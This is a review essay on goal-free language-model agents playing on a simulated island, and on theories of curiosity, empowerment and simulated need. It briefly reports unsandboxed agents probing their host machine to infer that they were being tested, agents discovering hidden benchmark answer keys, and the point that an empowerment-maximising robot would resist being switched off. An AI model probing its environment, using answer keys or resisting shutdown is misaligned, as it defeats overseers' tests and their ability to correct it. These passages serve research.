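AutoDiscovery starts without a research question, but it still has the goal of finding results that change a language model's belief. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents on a small simulated island with no goal, score or reward, and recorded what the agents did for thirty hours. Most of the activities the agents chose came from human culture, but they had to work out for themselves how to do them on the island.

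### The island and the instructions

The researchers' agent, Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant (Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7) connected to a physics simulation of an island. The island has flat-topped hills of different heights, the tallest of which is called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko receives only a text list of every object's position, size and colour. It acts by typing one of six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place or throw. If the rock lands hard enough, new cubes appear. The researchers built this in to see whether the agents would discover it.

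Thirteen copies of Eko started from identical conditions. Every hour, the program cleared each agent's context (the text the model can currently take into account) and reset the island. Only the agent's folder of files survived, including one file for past events and one for knowledge and techniques. The researchers added these resets because agents that ran for several hours without one became less active and often fell into idle loops. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue "doing whatever you want to do".

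The agents had no task, but they were given a good deal of direction. A file called SOUL.md described them as naturally curious and easily bored, with a love of exploring and learning. To test how much this mattered, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the original agents were probably not just acting out the description. But the five new agents still received the messages to continue, and they still had the template for the knowledge file. The template included instructions to separate verified facts from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which strongly suggested that an agent should be testing things.

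Changing the model made more difference. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, all with the full instructions, took up a much narrower range of activities than the Claude agents. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded laying out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time resting or editing their files. The island and the added instructions were the same for all the agents, so the difference came largely from the model or the coding assistant it ran in. The experiment can't separate the two because each model ran in its own maker's assistant.

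### What the agents did

Agent 9 reached the Spire in its second hour and spelled "EKO" in cubes in its fourth. In the fifth hour it accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial to it. Later it laid the ring on a hill as a basketball hoop and set up ten cubes as bowling pins for the rock to knock over. From the fifteenth hour on, it mostly laid patterns on the ground, a different one every hour, ending with constellations such as Orion and the Southern Cross.

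Eight of the thirteen agents climbed the Spire, the last of them in its final hour. Some also rested. After agent 9 finished a spiral galaxy, it said it was resting on the galaxy's edge and answered each of the next few prompts with a single full stop.

GPT-5 behaved nothing like this in the potion game, where it found one recipe and used it over and over. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why, but they show that language models without an assigned goal can behave differently from one another.

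Agent 12 spent most of its run drawing with cubes. At the start of each session it read its list of finished figures and picked one that was missing, such as an anchor, then a sailboat to go with it. This is close to novelty search done by hand, with the list as the archive of past behaviours and the shape's name as the behaviour descriptor. It also has a familiar weakness, since a butterfly counts as new if nobody has drawn one, even though an observer who had watched the first twenty figures would learn very little from the twenty-first. The hourly resets may have encouraged this habit, because each session began with a summary of past achievements and the easiest way to continue a list is to add another item.

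### Whether it was play

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents' behaviour had four signatures of play, which they take from philosophers and biologists who have tried to define it.

The agents made up unnecessary rules and obstacles. Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes, then tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. The agents also returned to activities and varied them. Agent 1, for example, went from throwing and catching one block to juggling several objects. Some of the play was make-believe. Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in place of the hour hand. The agents seemed to pursue goals for their own sake, without being strongly attached to them.

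In the most striking example of the last signature, agent 10 cancelled its own record. A program it had written to juggle two blocks reported fifty successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. The agent noticed that this was impossible, since a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had been grabbing each block again almost as soon as it let go. Although nobody had asked for a record or would have objected to a false one, the agent wrote a correction into its memory, changed the timing, and managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

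The researchers also used language models to score the agents' behavior. In one analysis, Claude Opus 5 read transcripts with the model names removed, picked out episodes and rated each from 0 to 100 on the four signatures. Opus 4.7 agents had a total score about five times that of agents running Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. The total is a sum over all episodes, so an agent that does more will score higher even if each episode is no more playful. The judge also comes from the same company as the models it judged, and it rated them with a rubric that describes people with balls, keyboards and cardboard boxes.

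In a second analysis, a language model catalogued 682 episodes from 23 runs, or about 38 for each Claude agent, 22 for each Kimi agent and 15 for each GPT-5.5 agent. The standard for inclusion was loose. For example, one entry describes agent 1 checking how fast the simulation's clock ran and then re-measuring its own walking speed, which most people would call calibration.

The fourth signature, doing something for its own sake, has a more serious problem. Its rubric scores whether the agent changed its goals flexibly, so an agent earns full marks for setting out to build a tower and turning it into a bridge. Someone doing a tedious job for money may change plans just as readily. Cloos and colleagues say they are describing behaviour and leaving open whether the agents enjoyed anything, but "for its own sake" is a claim about why an agent acts, and flexibility is weak evidence for it.

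### Learning by writing notes

The evidence that the agents learned is stronger. After the thirty hours, the researchers gave each agent a fresh copy of the island, an explicit goal and one hour to pursue it. They compared the thirteen experienced agents with thirteen novices that had the same model and empty memory files.

| Goal for the hour | Experienced agents | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-cube towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; most built, 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; most built, 6 |
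| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single column | Similar to novices | Similar to experienced agents |

The model's weights never changed, so anything the agents had learned must have been in their files. To test this, Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of a chosen technique from an agent's memory and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal. The island has only enough cubes for two towers of five, so building more requires making new cubes with the rock. When the researchers deleted this trick from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three goals stayed the same. This is good evidence that what the agents had written in their files caused the difference, although the researchers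 tested only three agents, which they picked for the purpose.

Memory could also do harm. Agent 7 had recorded that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted this false belief, it built significantly taller towers. Agent 12 recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body by about two centimetres, and advised its future self not to waste time on climbing. Other agents climbed hills by jumping throughout their runs, but agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform during the thirty hours or in the tests afterwards. It may have drawn so many pictures partly because it believed it couldn't leave the ground.

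A mistake like that has very little effect on the agent that makes it. Agent 12 missed the hills but ran for the full thirty hours like the others. An agent that steps off the edge reappears at its starting point, and the ring that agent 9 lost at sea was back at the next reset. Damage lasts from one hour to the next only in the memory files, and the program restarts an agent on schedule however bad its notes are.

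The experiment compared thirty hours on the island with none, so the results don't show that play in particular is a good way to learn. A third group, told to spend thirty hours studying the island's physics as thoroughly as possible, might have learned more than the agents that stopped to build constellations, or less if wandering led those agents to things they wouldn't have found by following a plan.

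### Borrowed ends and discovered means

The agents on the island took their ends, meaning what they tried to bring about, from human text, but they had to find the means themselves. Bowling, basketball, hearts, clock faces and constellations are all human inventions, and an agent that had never seen human text would have no reason to put ten cubes in a triangle and roll a rock at them. No text describes how to make a hoop out of a particular ring on a particular hill, so the agents had to find that out by trying.

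Agent 9 set out to "wear" a ring, a goal obviously borrowed from people. It first tried to place the ring around its own body, but the simulation blocked this because the space was occupied. So it put the ring at the spot where agents reappear after a fall, walked off the edge of the island, and reappeared standing inside the ring.

The most impressive method, which surprised the researchers, was to throw a cube in the middle of a jump. An agent standing on the ground can't throw a cube high enough to reach the top of the Spire. Agent 1 predicted that a throw in mid-jump would reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32.24. The agent considered two explanations: the jump might simply have raised the point of release, or the cube might have picked up some of the body's upward speed. To distinguish them, it threw a cube on the way down, when the release point would still be higher than on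 the ground but the body's speed would work against the throw. That throw reached only 16.27, compared with 19.55 for a standing throw, which fits only the second explanation.

The simulation's code bears this out. For a throw in direction $\hat d$ at speed $s$, capped at 10, the cube starts with velocity

$$\vec v = s\,\hat d + 6\,\hat y + 0.35\,\vec v_{\text{body}},$$

where $\hat y$ points straight up. A full-speed upward throw from a standing position therefore starts at 16. If the body is rising at 10, the throw starts at 19.5, and because height grows with the square of speed, the cube rises nearly half as far again. Six of the thirteen agents discovered this and tested it properly. None of the 26 agents running smaller Claude models did, but those ran for only ten hours, and just three of the six had made the discovery by then.

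Cloos and colleagues did not know that their island allowed this. They had used GPT-5.5 to write the code from a general description, and it had added the last term without being asked, presumably because thrown objects keep the thrower's motion in reality and in many games. Agent 1 could have taken the idea it tested from any introduction to mechanics, but it had to find out for itself that the island worked this way.

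That distinction matters because borrowed physics could also mislead the agents. One agent concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. But the island has no air, and the agent's measurements weren't comparable. Human precedent suggested both this hypothesis and the true one, and both sound reasonable, so only careful tests on the island could tell them apart.

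The agents could learn from the island whether a method worked, but not whether a goal was worth pursuing. They could see whether a cube had reached the Spire, but no result of a bowling game could show them that bowling was the wrong way to spend an hour. According to the argument from borrowing, a model can't judge well where there is no human precedent. These agents are good evidence against that claim when it comes to methods, because the environment can show whether a method works even when human text can't. They are much weaker evidence about choosing goals, which is what an interestingness model has to do.

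This argument can be taken too far, because some ends were specific to the island. One agent's "Grand Slam", for example, meant placing a cube on each of the island's eleven hills within a single session. This resembles the way people collect complete sets, but almost any activity resembles something people do if it is described loosely enough. The researchers may also have missed unfamiliar ends, because they classified activities using a fixed list that included "basketball" and "mandala" and grouped everything else together. A harder test would place agents in a world where human games make no sense, perhaps one without solid objects, and observe what they do.

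### Other agents without a task

The borrowing is more obvious in a plainer setting. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, a folder of files and told it to set its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers. It solved these tasks very well, but they are standard programming exercises, and the researchers attribute the choices to patterns in the training data. The tasks also gave it little to discover, since a leap-year checker works the same way everywhere.

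Much of the repetition occurred because the agent sometimes failed to record that it had finished a task, or saved the answer but not the task, and then set itself the same task again. It explored its folder only when the prompt told it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same files. Eko's much more elaborate memory templates and far more capable model probably account for some of the difference between the two.

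Other open-ended deployments suggest that initiative depends on the set-up. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports that agents with persistent memory and no task settled into one of three patterns: building a project, investigating their own methods, or philosophising. Eko's creators saw a little of the second pattern when they ran early versions without a sandbox. Those agents could look around the host computer, and some worked out that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. *OpenLife* (2026) describes six agents that talked to people and to one another on the messaging service Discord. At first they did almost nothing except respond to messages. Most of their activity became self-initiated only after the researchers changed the system to address this.

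### Five commitments for a curious agent

Whether Eko is curious or just busy depends on what curiosity requires. Amayuelas and colleagues set out their requirements as five commitments and propose behavioural tests for the first four, meant for systems in which the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model. They say that until such a system has been through these tests, we should conclude only that nobody has demonstrated its curiosity, not that it lacks curiosity.

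They don't discuss Eko, and Cloos and colleagues don't use the commitments. The right-hand column of the table, which applies the commitments to Eko, is therefore new, and neither group has endorsed it.

| Commitment | Proposed test | Evidence from the island |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and the tester scores the prediction | Agent 1 wrote down predictions before some throws, but nobody scored predictions systematically |
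| Update from interaction | Prediction errors on new cases fall after a set of observations, and fall more than for an agent that did not receive them | Experienced agents beat novices at three goals out of four, but the goals measured success, not prediction |
| Act to learn | Among actions equally useful for a task, the agent prefers the most informative, and the preference vanishes when the tester removes the intrinsic signal | Agents ran some well-chosen experiments, but there was no separate signal to remove |
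| Retain the improvement | Accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing the stored files as well | Skills survived hourly resets, and a skill disappeared when researchers erased the notes about it |
| Choose what to investigate | None | Agents raised their own questions about an island that people had designed |

Eko comes closest to passing the fourth test. The agents kept their skills even though the researchers cleared the context every hour, but deleting the notes about a technique removed the matching skill. Eko falls short only because the researchers measured how well the agents did things, not how well they predicted them.

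The third is the main difficulty. Throwing while falling was an excellent experiment because its result would distinguish between two explanations. But an agent learns almost nothing about the island by spending an hour laying out a hexagram with the same twelve cubes, and some agents spent most of their time that way. The test also requires disabling whatever makes the agent prefer informative actions. The closest one can come to this in Eko is removing SOUL.md, and that changed little. If Eko has a preference for learning, it is probably in the model's weights, and nobody yet knows how to isolate it there.

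Amayuelas and colleagues would not accept good notes as a substitute. They object that Voyager, an earlier agent that plays Minecraft and saves its skills as programs, has no part that scores predictions about the environment, so it can't choose actions to improve them. Eko goes a little further, because some of its notes are predictions. Agent 9's file contains a rough formula for how high a cube will go, with an untested forecast for a throw from the top of the Spire. The third test would establish whether such forecasts guide what the agent does next or go unused.

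#### Does reading the context count as learning?

The main objection to this framework is that language models already improve their predictions through interaction. After reading a hundred results from an environment, a model predicts the next one better than it did at the start, although its weights haven't changed. Some researchers interpret this in-context learning as a kind of Bayesian inference, in which the model narrows down which of the situations from its training it is now in.

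Amayuelas and colleagues grant that in-context learning may satisfy the first two commitments, but argue that it fails the next two. A model can predict better as its context grows without choosing actions in order to learn from them, and it loses that improvement once the observations drop out of the context.

The second half of that reply is weak against an agent like Eko, which writes its conclusions to files and reads them back. The framework permits improvements to be stored as text in this way. The dispute is then almost entirely about whether the agent acts in order to learn. The slogan that language models only sample from a fixed distribution matters less than it appears to, because the system Amayuelas and colleagues present as a good example also has fixed weights.

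### WorldLLM, a system built to investigate

That system is the subject of Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*. Amayuelas and colleagues say that it shows the first four commitments at work. Its world is a text game with water, plants and animals. Water makes a seed grow, a grown plant makes a small baby herbivore grow, and a large one needs two plants. Three components take turns:

1. The Experimenter, a small neural network, acts in the game and collects results.
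2. The Scientist, a language model, reads the results and writes a set of hypotheses $H$ in plain English about how the game works.
3. The Statistician, the same language model in another role, reads the hypotheses and gives a probability to each result $s'$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$.

The Scientist's hypotheses are good if they make the collected results likely, so their score is

$$S(H) = \sum \log P(s' \mid s, a, H).$$

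The program always accepts a new set of hypotheses that scores higher than the current one. It accepts a lower-scoring set with probability $e^{S_{\text{new}} - S_{\text{old}}}$, which is about 37 per cent when the score drops by 1. This lets the search leave an explanation that fits fairly well but can't be improved by small changes.

The Experimenter's reward is $-\log P(s' \mid s, a, H)$, which is large when the current hypotheses assigned the result a low probability. This is prediction-error curiosity, but the predictions come from a theory that people can read.

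Without hypotheses, the model's top three guesses never included the right outcome when something grew. With the final hypotheses, they included it 74 per cent of the time for plants and 29 per cent for large herbivores, but only 2 per cent for small herbivores. Levy and colleagues also tried rewarding learning progress, which did far worse because estimates for single events were too noisy. Grouping events into types helped, but the researchers had to supply the types.

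Prediction error worked as a reward partly because of how the game describes events. The most complicated events also have the longest descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict, so the reward led the Experimenter to them. Levy and colleagues don't expect this to happen in richer environments. Curious agents in video games benefited from a similar coincidence.

The theories were also less general than they sound. When the researchers changed the wording of the game's descriptions, success at predicting growth fell back to zero. Many of the hypotheses contained examples copied from the old wording instead of a rule such as "plants need water". The researchers used a small model, Phi-3-mini, and a more capable one might do better. The commitments describe how a system selects its actions, so satisfying them doesn't show that it learns anything worth knowing. WorldLLM satisfies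 an explicit definition of curiosity and learned that watering seeds makes them grow, while Eko, which has not been shown to be curious, ran a controlled experiment on falling bodies.

### Agents that ignore what they find

An agent with a task may be less observant than one without. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put complete solutions in the environments of three standard tests for language-model agents, where the agents were likely to come across them. They then counted how often an agent saw that a solution was there and how often it acted on it, such as by opening the file.

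On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents saw the solution in about 80 per cent of attempts and used or examined it in 37 to 50 per cent. The gap was much wider in AppWorld, where agents manage simulated emails and calendars. In 97.5 per cent of attempts, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b read in the documentation that a certain command would return the complete solution, but it ran the command in only 0.5 per cent.

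Engländer and colleagues conclude that these agents lack "environmental curiosity", the capacity to recognise and investigate something unexpected and relevant. A model trained not to cheat might also leave an answer key alone, but that can't easily explain all their findings. On Terminal-Bench, letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer raised the share of discovered solutions that it followed up from 18 to 46 per cent. Removing a specialised editing tool also made agents more likely to investigate. The prompt that worked best with hidden solutions told agents to examine every discovered file before proceeding. It also gave the best results on the ordinary version of Terminal-Bench, where there was nothing to cheat with.

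Training on a narrow range of tasks had a similar drawback. A model trained on AppWorld's own tasks solved 44 per cent of them at the first attempt, compared with 35 per cent for a model trained on more varied work. But the AppWorld-trained model followed up the hidden solutions less often, and it solved slightly fewer tasks than the other model when each had ten attempts at every task.

One of Eko's novices is a small example of the opposite. Its goal for the hour was to build as many five-cube towers as possible. It built two, worked out that its twelve cubes weren't enough for a third, and declared the goal met. The automatic message kept it going, so it climbed a low hill for fun, fetched the rock and put it down. Then it noticed a new cube and stopped to investigate. It threw the rock again, got more cubes, and finished the hour with five towers.

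## Agents that have something to lose

The agents on the simulated island could waste an hour or write false notes, but the program restarted them whatever they did. Animals also explore, but they can starve or get eaten. If animals are curious because they can die, then curiosity comes from having something at stake and is not a substitute for it. In that case, a curious machine would have curiosity without the stakes that produce it in animals.

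### Curious animals

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys learned to solve a mechanical puzzle without getting any food for it. They had to work six catches, clasps and levers in the right order. They kept at it until they were highly accurate, and Harlow wrote that their learning curve looked just like that of animals working for food or water.

The philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023) discusses this study alongside several others in *Knowledge and surprise*. In a 1925 experiment, rats returned to their cages after 24 hours without food. If the bedding had been changed, they explored it before turning to the food in front of them. In 1931 another researcher found that rats would cross a floor that gave painful shocks to reach somewhere new, even when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. When researchers dropped clams and plastic toys into octopus tanks, hungry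 octopuses touched the clams more than sated ones did, but both explored the toys equally. The octopus result is especially helpful because it suggests that the animals' interest in the toys did not depend on hunger.

One reading of these experiments is that animals can be curious without any present need. Another is that curiosity is a habit of mind that evolved in animals that can die, because those that explored left more descendants. The readings are compatible, since the first concerns what makes a particular rat explore and the second concerns why there are rats that explore. Nagel cites the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's observation that play and exploration appear too early in life for a young animal to have learned them by associating them with food or comfort. The animal seems to inherit its curiosity rather than learn that curiosity is useful.

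Neither reading rules out a curious machine with nothing to lose, since a designer could give a machine what the rat inherited from its ancestors. To rule it out, an enactivist needs the stronger claim that curiosity selects well only in a creature that currently has needs of its own. Experiments on animals can hardly test this, because even a well-fed rat will get hungry again, and there are no rats without needs to compare it with.

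### Which rewards would evolution choose?

Computer simulations can separate curiosity from need more easily. Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward as given, and as Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, point out, this leaves its source and nature unspecified. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, proposed treating the reward as something that evolution selects. An animal learns by pursuing its rewards, while evolution judges the animal by its fitness, and the two need not coincide. The best reward function is the one whose owners end up fittest across the environments they may be born into:

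$$R^* = \arg\max_R\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\text{life of an agent that learns from } R)\big],$$

where $F$ measures fitness over a whole life.

An invented example shows why the best reward might not be fitness itself. A simulated animal lives for 200 days and eats only nuts, whose shells are empty until day 101. Learning to crack a shell takes 40 days of practice, after which the animal can eat one kernel a day. If it is rewarded only for eating, it has no reason to practise on empty shells, so it starts on day 101 and eats 60 kernels. If it also gets a small reward for cracking any shell, it cracks empty ones from the start, which would look like play to an observer. It is already skilled when the kernels arrive and eats 100. Although fitness depends only on kernels eaten, a search for the fittest reward function will pick the one that also rewards cracking empty shells.

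Singh and colleagues concluded from two computational experiments that optimal rewards can produce both intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. In a companion paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis argue that there is no sharp line between the two, and that rewards lie on a continuum according to how directly they relate to evolutionary success. In the example, eating a kernel relates to it more directly than cracking an empty shell does.

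This framework explains how curiosity could have come from the struggle to survive, but it also weakens the connection with death. Both animals in the example live for exactly 200 days. The search requires that some lives count as more successful than others and that the rewards behind those lives spread. Mortality is only one way for this selection to happen, so creatures that never died but reproduced at different rates could evolve curiosity in the same way.

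Evolution would still have to settle on what to be curious about. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, a 2025 simulation study, compared six intrinsic rewards: novelty, surprise, information gain, a simplified form of empowerment, and two newer measures. They generated environments that differed in the number of places, the connections between them and the randomness of moves. The agents started out knowing nothing and counted the results of their actions. For an action $a$ taken in state $s$, they estimated the chance of ending up in $s'$ as

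$$\hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{C_{s,a,s'} + 1/N}{C_{s,a} + 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of states, $C_{s,a}$ is how often the agent has tried the action there, and $C_{s,a,s'}$ is how often it led to $s'$. With ten states, an action that led to the same place in three tries out of four gets an estimate of 3.1/5, or 62 per cent.

Gruaz and colleagues measured how quickly agents found every state, how accurate their estimates of the environment became and how evenly they kept visiting the states. The last measure matters because an agent that explores everything once and then settles in one place will miss food that later appears elsewhere. With few exceptions, information gain was the best reward for discovering states and learning the environment, and novelty was best for visiting states evenly. Combining the two came close to the best performance on all three measures and also did very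 well at collecting external rewards.

The combination's success supports the idea that curiosity is useful in many settings. It doesn't show that animals became curious for this reason, because the researchers chose which rewards to compare. The result is also some evidence for the performance claim, since the agents explored well without having needs to direct their search. But the three measures counted every state equally, so an agent that found a poisonous pond scored the same as one that found a clean pond.

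### Keeping options open

Curiosity rewards an agent for what it learns, while empowerment rewards it for being in a state where it could do many things. A dead agent can do nothing, so dying reduces the empowerment reward without a separate penalty.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how a corkscrew would affect their survival. Salge and colleagues suggest that people prefer health to sickness and freedom to imprisonment for a similar reason, since each leaves them better prepared for whatever happens next.

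To measure preparedness, they borrow channel capacity from the theory of communication, where it is the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Here the world is the line. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it through its sensors. In a situation $r$, its empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}(r) = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t \mid r).$$

$I$ is the information that the agent's action $A_t$ gives about its next sensor reading $S_{t+1}$. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose among its actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, not what it does. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

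In a simple example, an agent on a grid can sense its own position and move north, south, east or west. In the open, the four moves lead to four different squares, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, so there are three possible results and $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. A dead agent always gets the same reading, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The table adds a cliff edge, where one of the four moves is fatal, and shows what happens when the agent looks two moves ahead.

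| Situation | Results after one move | Empowerment | Results after two moves | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 4 | 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Cliff edge | 4 | 2 bits | 7 | 2.81 bits |
| Dead | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment moves to the neighbouring square with the highest value. Even if it calculates each square's value by looking only one move ahead, it won't step off the cliff, because being dead is worth 0. But the edge and open ground have the same value. If it looks two moves ahead, the edge is worth less than open ground, because every plan that starts by stepping off ends in the same way. The agent then also has a reason to keep back from the edge.

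Empowerment also handles the noisy television well, because random static that appears whatever the agent does adds nothing to its empowerment. But if the agent has a remote control with 1,024 buttons, each of which brings up a different channel, holding the remote gives it 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as standing in an open field. The agent would keep holding the remote whether or not any of the channels was worth watching.

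The designer can prevent this by leaving the screen out of what the agent senses. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, a 2026 paper that applies the measure to groups, builds such a choice into the formula with a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. This choice has much the same role as the behaviour descriptor in novelty search. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek a goal that leaves it with few options. They also regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because it ranks situations whose workings the agent already knows and doesn't reward learning about new ones.

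### Is death bad for the agent?

In 2016, Guckelsberger and Salge argued in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that empowerment could give a machine the kind of value that enactivists say machines lack. They start with an agent whose existence is precarious because it needs energy and materials to keep going. To get them, it must be able to affect the world and sense what it has done. Empowerment measures that ability. An agent with zero empowerment has reached the limit of what it can survive, because it can do nothing to recover and will fall apart without outside help.

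Guckelsberger and Salge then argue that keeping empowerment above zero is circular in the way a living cell's self-maintenance is. An agent with some empowerment can use it to preserve its ability to act, much as a cell maintains the organisation that lets it maintain itself. Maximising empowerment also lets the agent treat some situations as better or worse than others, which Di Paolo's notion of adaptivity was meant to make possible. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge in a high wind. The agent can be intact until it falls, but it can still treat the edge as worse than the middle, because a gust is more likely to end its options there. They conclude that the values such an agent computes are about what matters for its own existence, so the relevance it finds in the world is its own.

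Guckelsberger and Salge say that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious. If a programmer added a minus sign to the code of the agent on the grid, it would walk off the cliff as reliably as it used to avoid it, and nothing about the grid makes one version correct and the other broken. The two versions would not be on a par for a cell, because a cell that sought its own destruction would soon stop existing. But that difference comes entirely from the cell's precariousness, not from the empowerment formula. Death on the grid is therefore only an outcome that the designer's scale ranks low. Death might be bad for a precarious agent, but it would have been bad before anyone calculated the agent's empowerment.

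So the argument explains how an agent could keep track of its stakes better than it explains how the agent comes to have them. Even for keeping track, empowerment is imperfect. If the agent on the grid has enough energy for six moves and looks five moves ahead, it can reach exactly as many squares as it could with energy for a hundred, so it has no warning that it is about to starve. Empowerment can also be zero in an organism that can still revive. A bacterial spore can lie dry and inactive for years, with no influence on anything, and revive when water returns. By Guckelsberger and Salge's definition, the spore is dead during that time because it can't recover by its own efforts.

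They accept something similar about robots. A switched-off robot has zero empowerment even if its battery is full, so a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop anyone from switching it off. But they admit that switching off an ordinary robot usually does little harm, because the robot, like a chair, will eventually decay but doesn't have to repair itself continually.

*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends the measure to include an agent's control over its internal "need spaces", such as its physiological state, as well as its control over the outside world. The paper offers this as a reason why goals have value for the agent. The extension may help with starvation, because an agent that looked far enough ahead would value a full stomach for what it makes possible. In a simulated agent, the programmer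 still has to specify which internal variables are needs.

### Eating in order to keep moving

In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) propose that an animal's overall objective is to keep acting in varied ways, and that it eats and drinks so that it can continue. Biologists usually take the opposite view, treating exploration as a means of getting food, safety and offspring.

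Their main version, the maximum occupancy principle, rewards an agent at every step with

$$H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) + \alpha\,H(p(\cdot \mid s,a)).$$

The first term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, which is high when the agent chooses freely among many actions. The second is the entropy of what happens next, weighted by $\alpha$. A negative $\alpha$ rewards predictable results and gives something close to empowerment.

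With $\alpha = 0$, a calculation shows how this formula can make an agent seek water, although it contains no reward for water. An agent earns 2 bits whenever it chooses freely among four moves, and each later step counts for nine tenths of the one before. If it could go on for ever, it would earn a total of $2/(1-0.9) = 20$ bits. But it will die of thirst in five steps unless it walks straight to a well, which also takes five steps and leaves it no choice of moves. Wandering until it dies earns about 8.2 bits. Walking to the well earns nothing for five steps and then, if the well never runs dry, $0.9^5 \times 20 \approx 11.8$ bits, so the agent walks to the well.

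Moreno-Bote and colleagues contrast this with giving the agent an infinite penalty for dying, which would make it stay as far from danger as possible, whereas an agent that values variety uses all the safe space. They describe thirst, pain and fatigue as warnings that the agent is near a state with no further options.

This account comes closer than most to explaining why a curious agent would care about staying alive. It also answers the repeated "why?" that exposed a weakness in The Painting Fool, because each goal serves a drive and each drive serves one permanent objective. But it leaves open why that objective is the agent's own. In the demonstration, which uses a simulated four-legged robot, the run ends when the robot's torso touches the ground. An insect in that position would get up, but the robot learns to avoid falling because the simulation treats a fall as death.

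The animal evidence does not favour this order over the usual one either. A hungry rat that explores new bedding before eating may be pursuing variety for its own sake, or it may have inherited a reward for exploring because exploring helped its ancestors find food. Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge that the overall objective could simply be survival. They also describe an awkward consequence of their preferred version, which is that a gambler who valued variety above all would stay forever at a roulette table with enough possible bets.

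### A network that its own answers can harm

The agents described so far calculate what would be bad for them, but the calculation runs equally well whatever happens to them. In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to make the machinery that does the calculating vulnerable. They took inspiration from homeostasis, the way a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within the range it can survive.

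Their example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. Normally the digits are only data, but in their design, digits can have an excitatory or inhibitory effect on the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes in response to each example. The network's answers therefore affect its later ability to learn.

Man and colleagues tested homeostatic networks under concept shift, in which the right label for a given image changes over time. A shape once labeled 3 might later be labeled 8, so a network has to unlearn the old label. The homeostatic networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. They also did better when the rate of change varied. Man and colleagues describe this as the benefit of having "skin in the game".

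This is rare experimental evidence that something like stakes improves performance. The complaint about the robot, that its hunger and thirst were only labels, does not apply here, because the digits change how the network learns regardless of what the effect is called.

The advantage could also have a more ordinary explanation. When labels keep changing, a network benefits from learning quickly after a change and more slowly once things settle, so any mechanism that adjusts the learning rate in roughly this way should help. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could record how the learning rate rises and falls in a homeostatic network, then impose the same sequence on a second network whose own answers don't affect its learning rate. If the second network did just as well on the same stream of examples, the timing of these changes would explain the advantage, and vulnerability would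 be only one way to produce that timing.

Unlike a cell whose metabolism stops, a network whose learning rate falls to zero doesn't break down. Losing the ability to learn is a handicap when the labels are shifting, but the network keeps everything it has learned for as long as someone stores the file.

### Real and simulated hunger

Enactivists object to simulated needs in general. A typical artificial animal has a variable called energy, which drops by one at each step and rises when the animal reaches food. A rule removes the animal when the variable reaches zero. If a programmer deletes the rule, the variable drops below zero and the animal carries on as before. A real animal dies of hunger because the processes that make up its body run on what it eats, so there is no such rule to delete.

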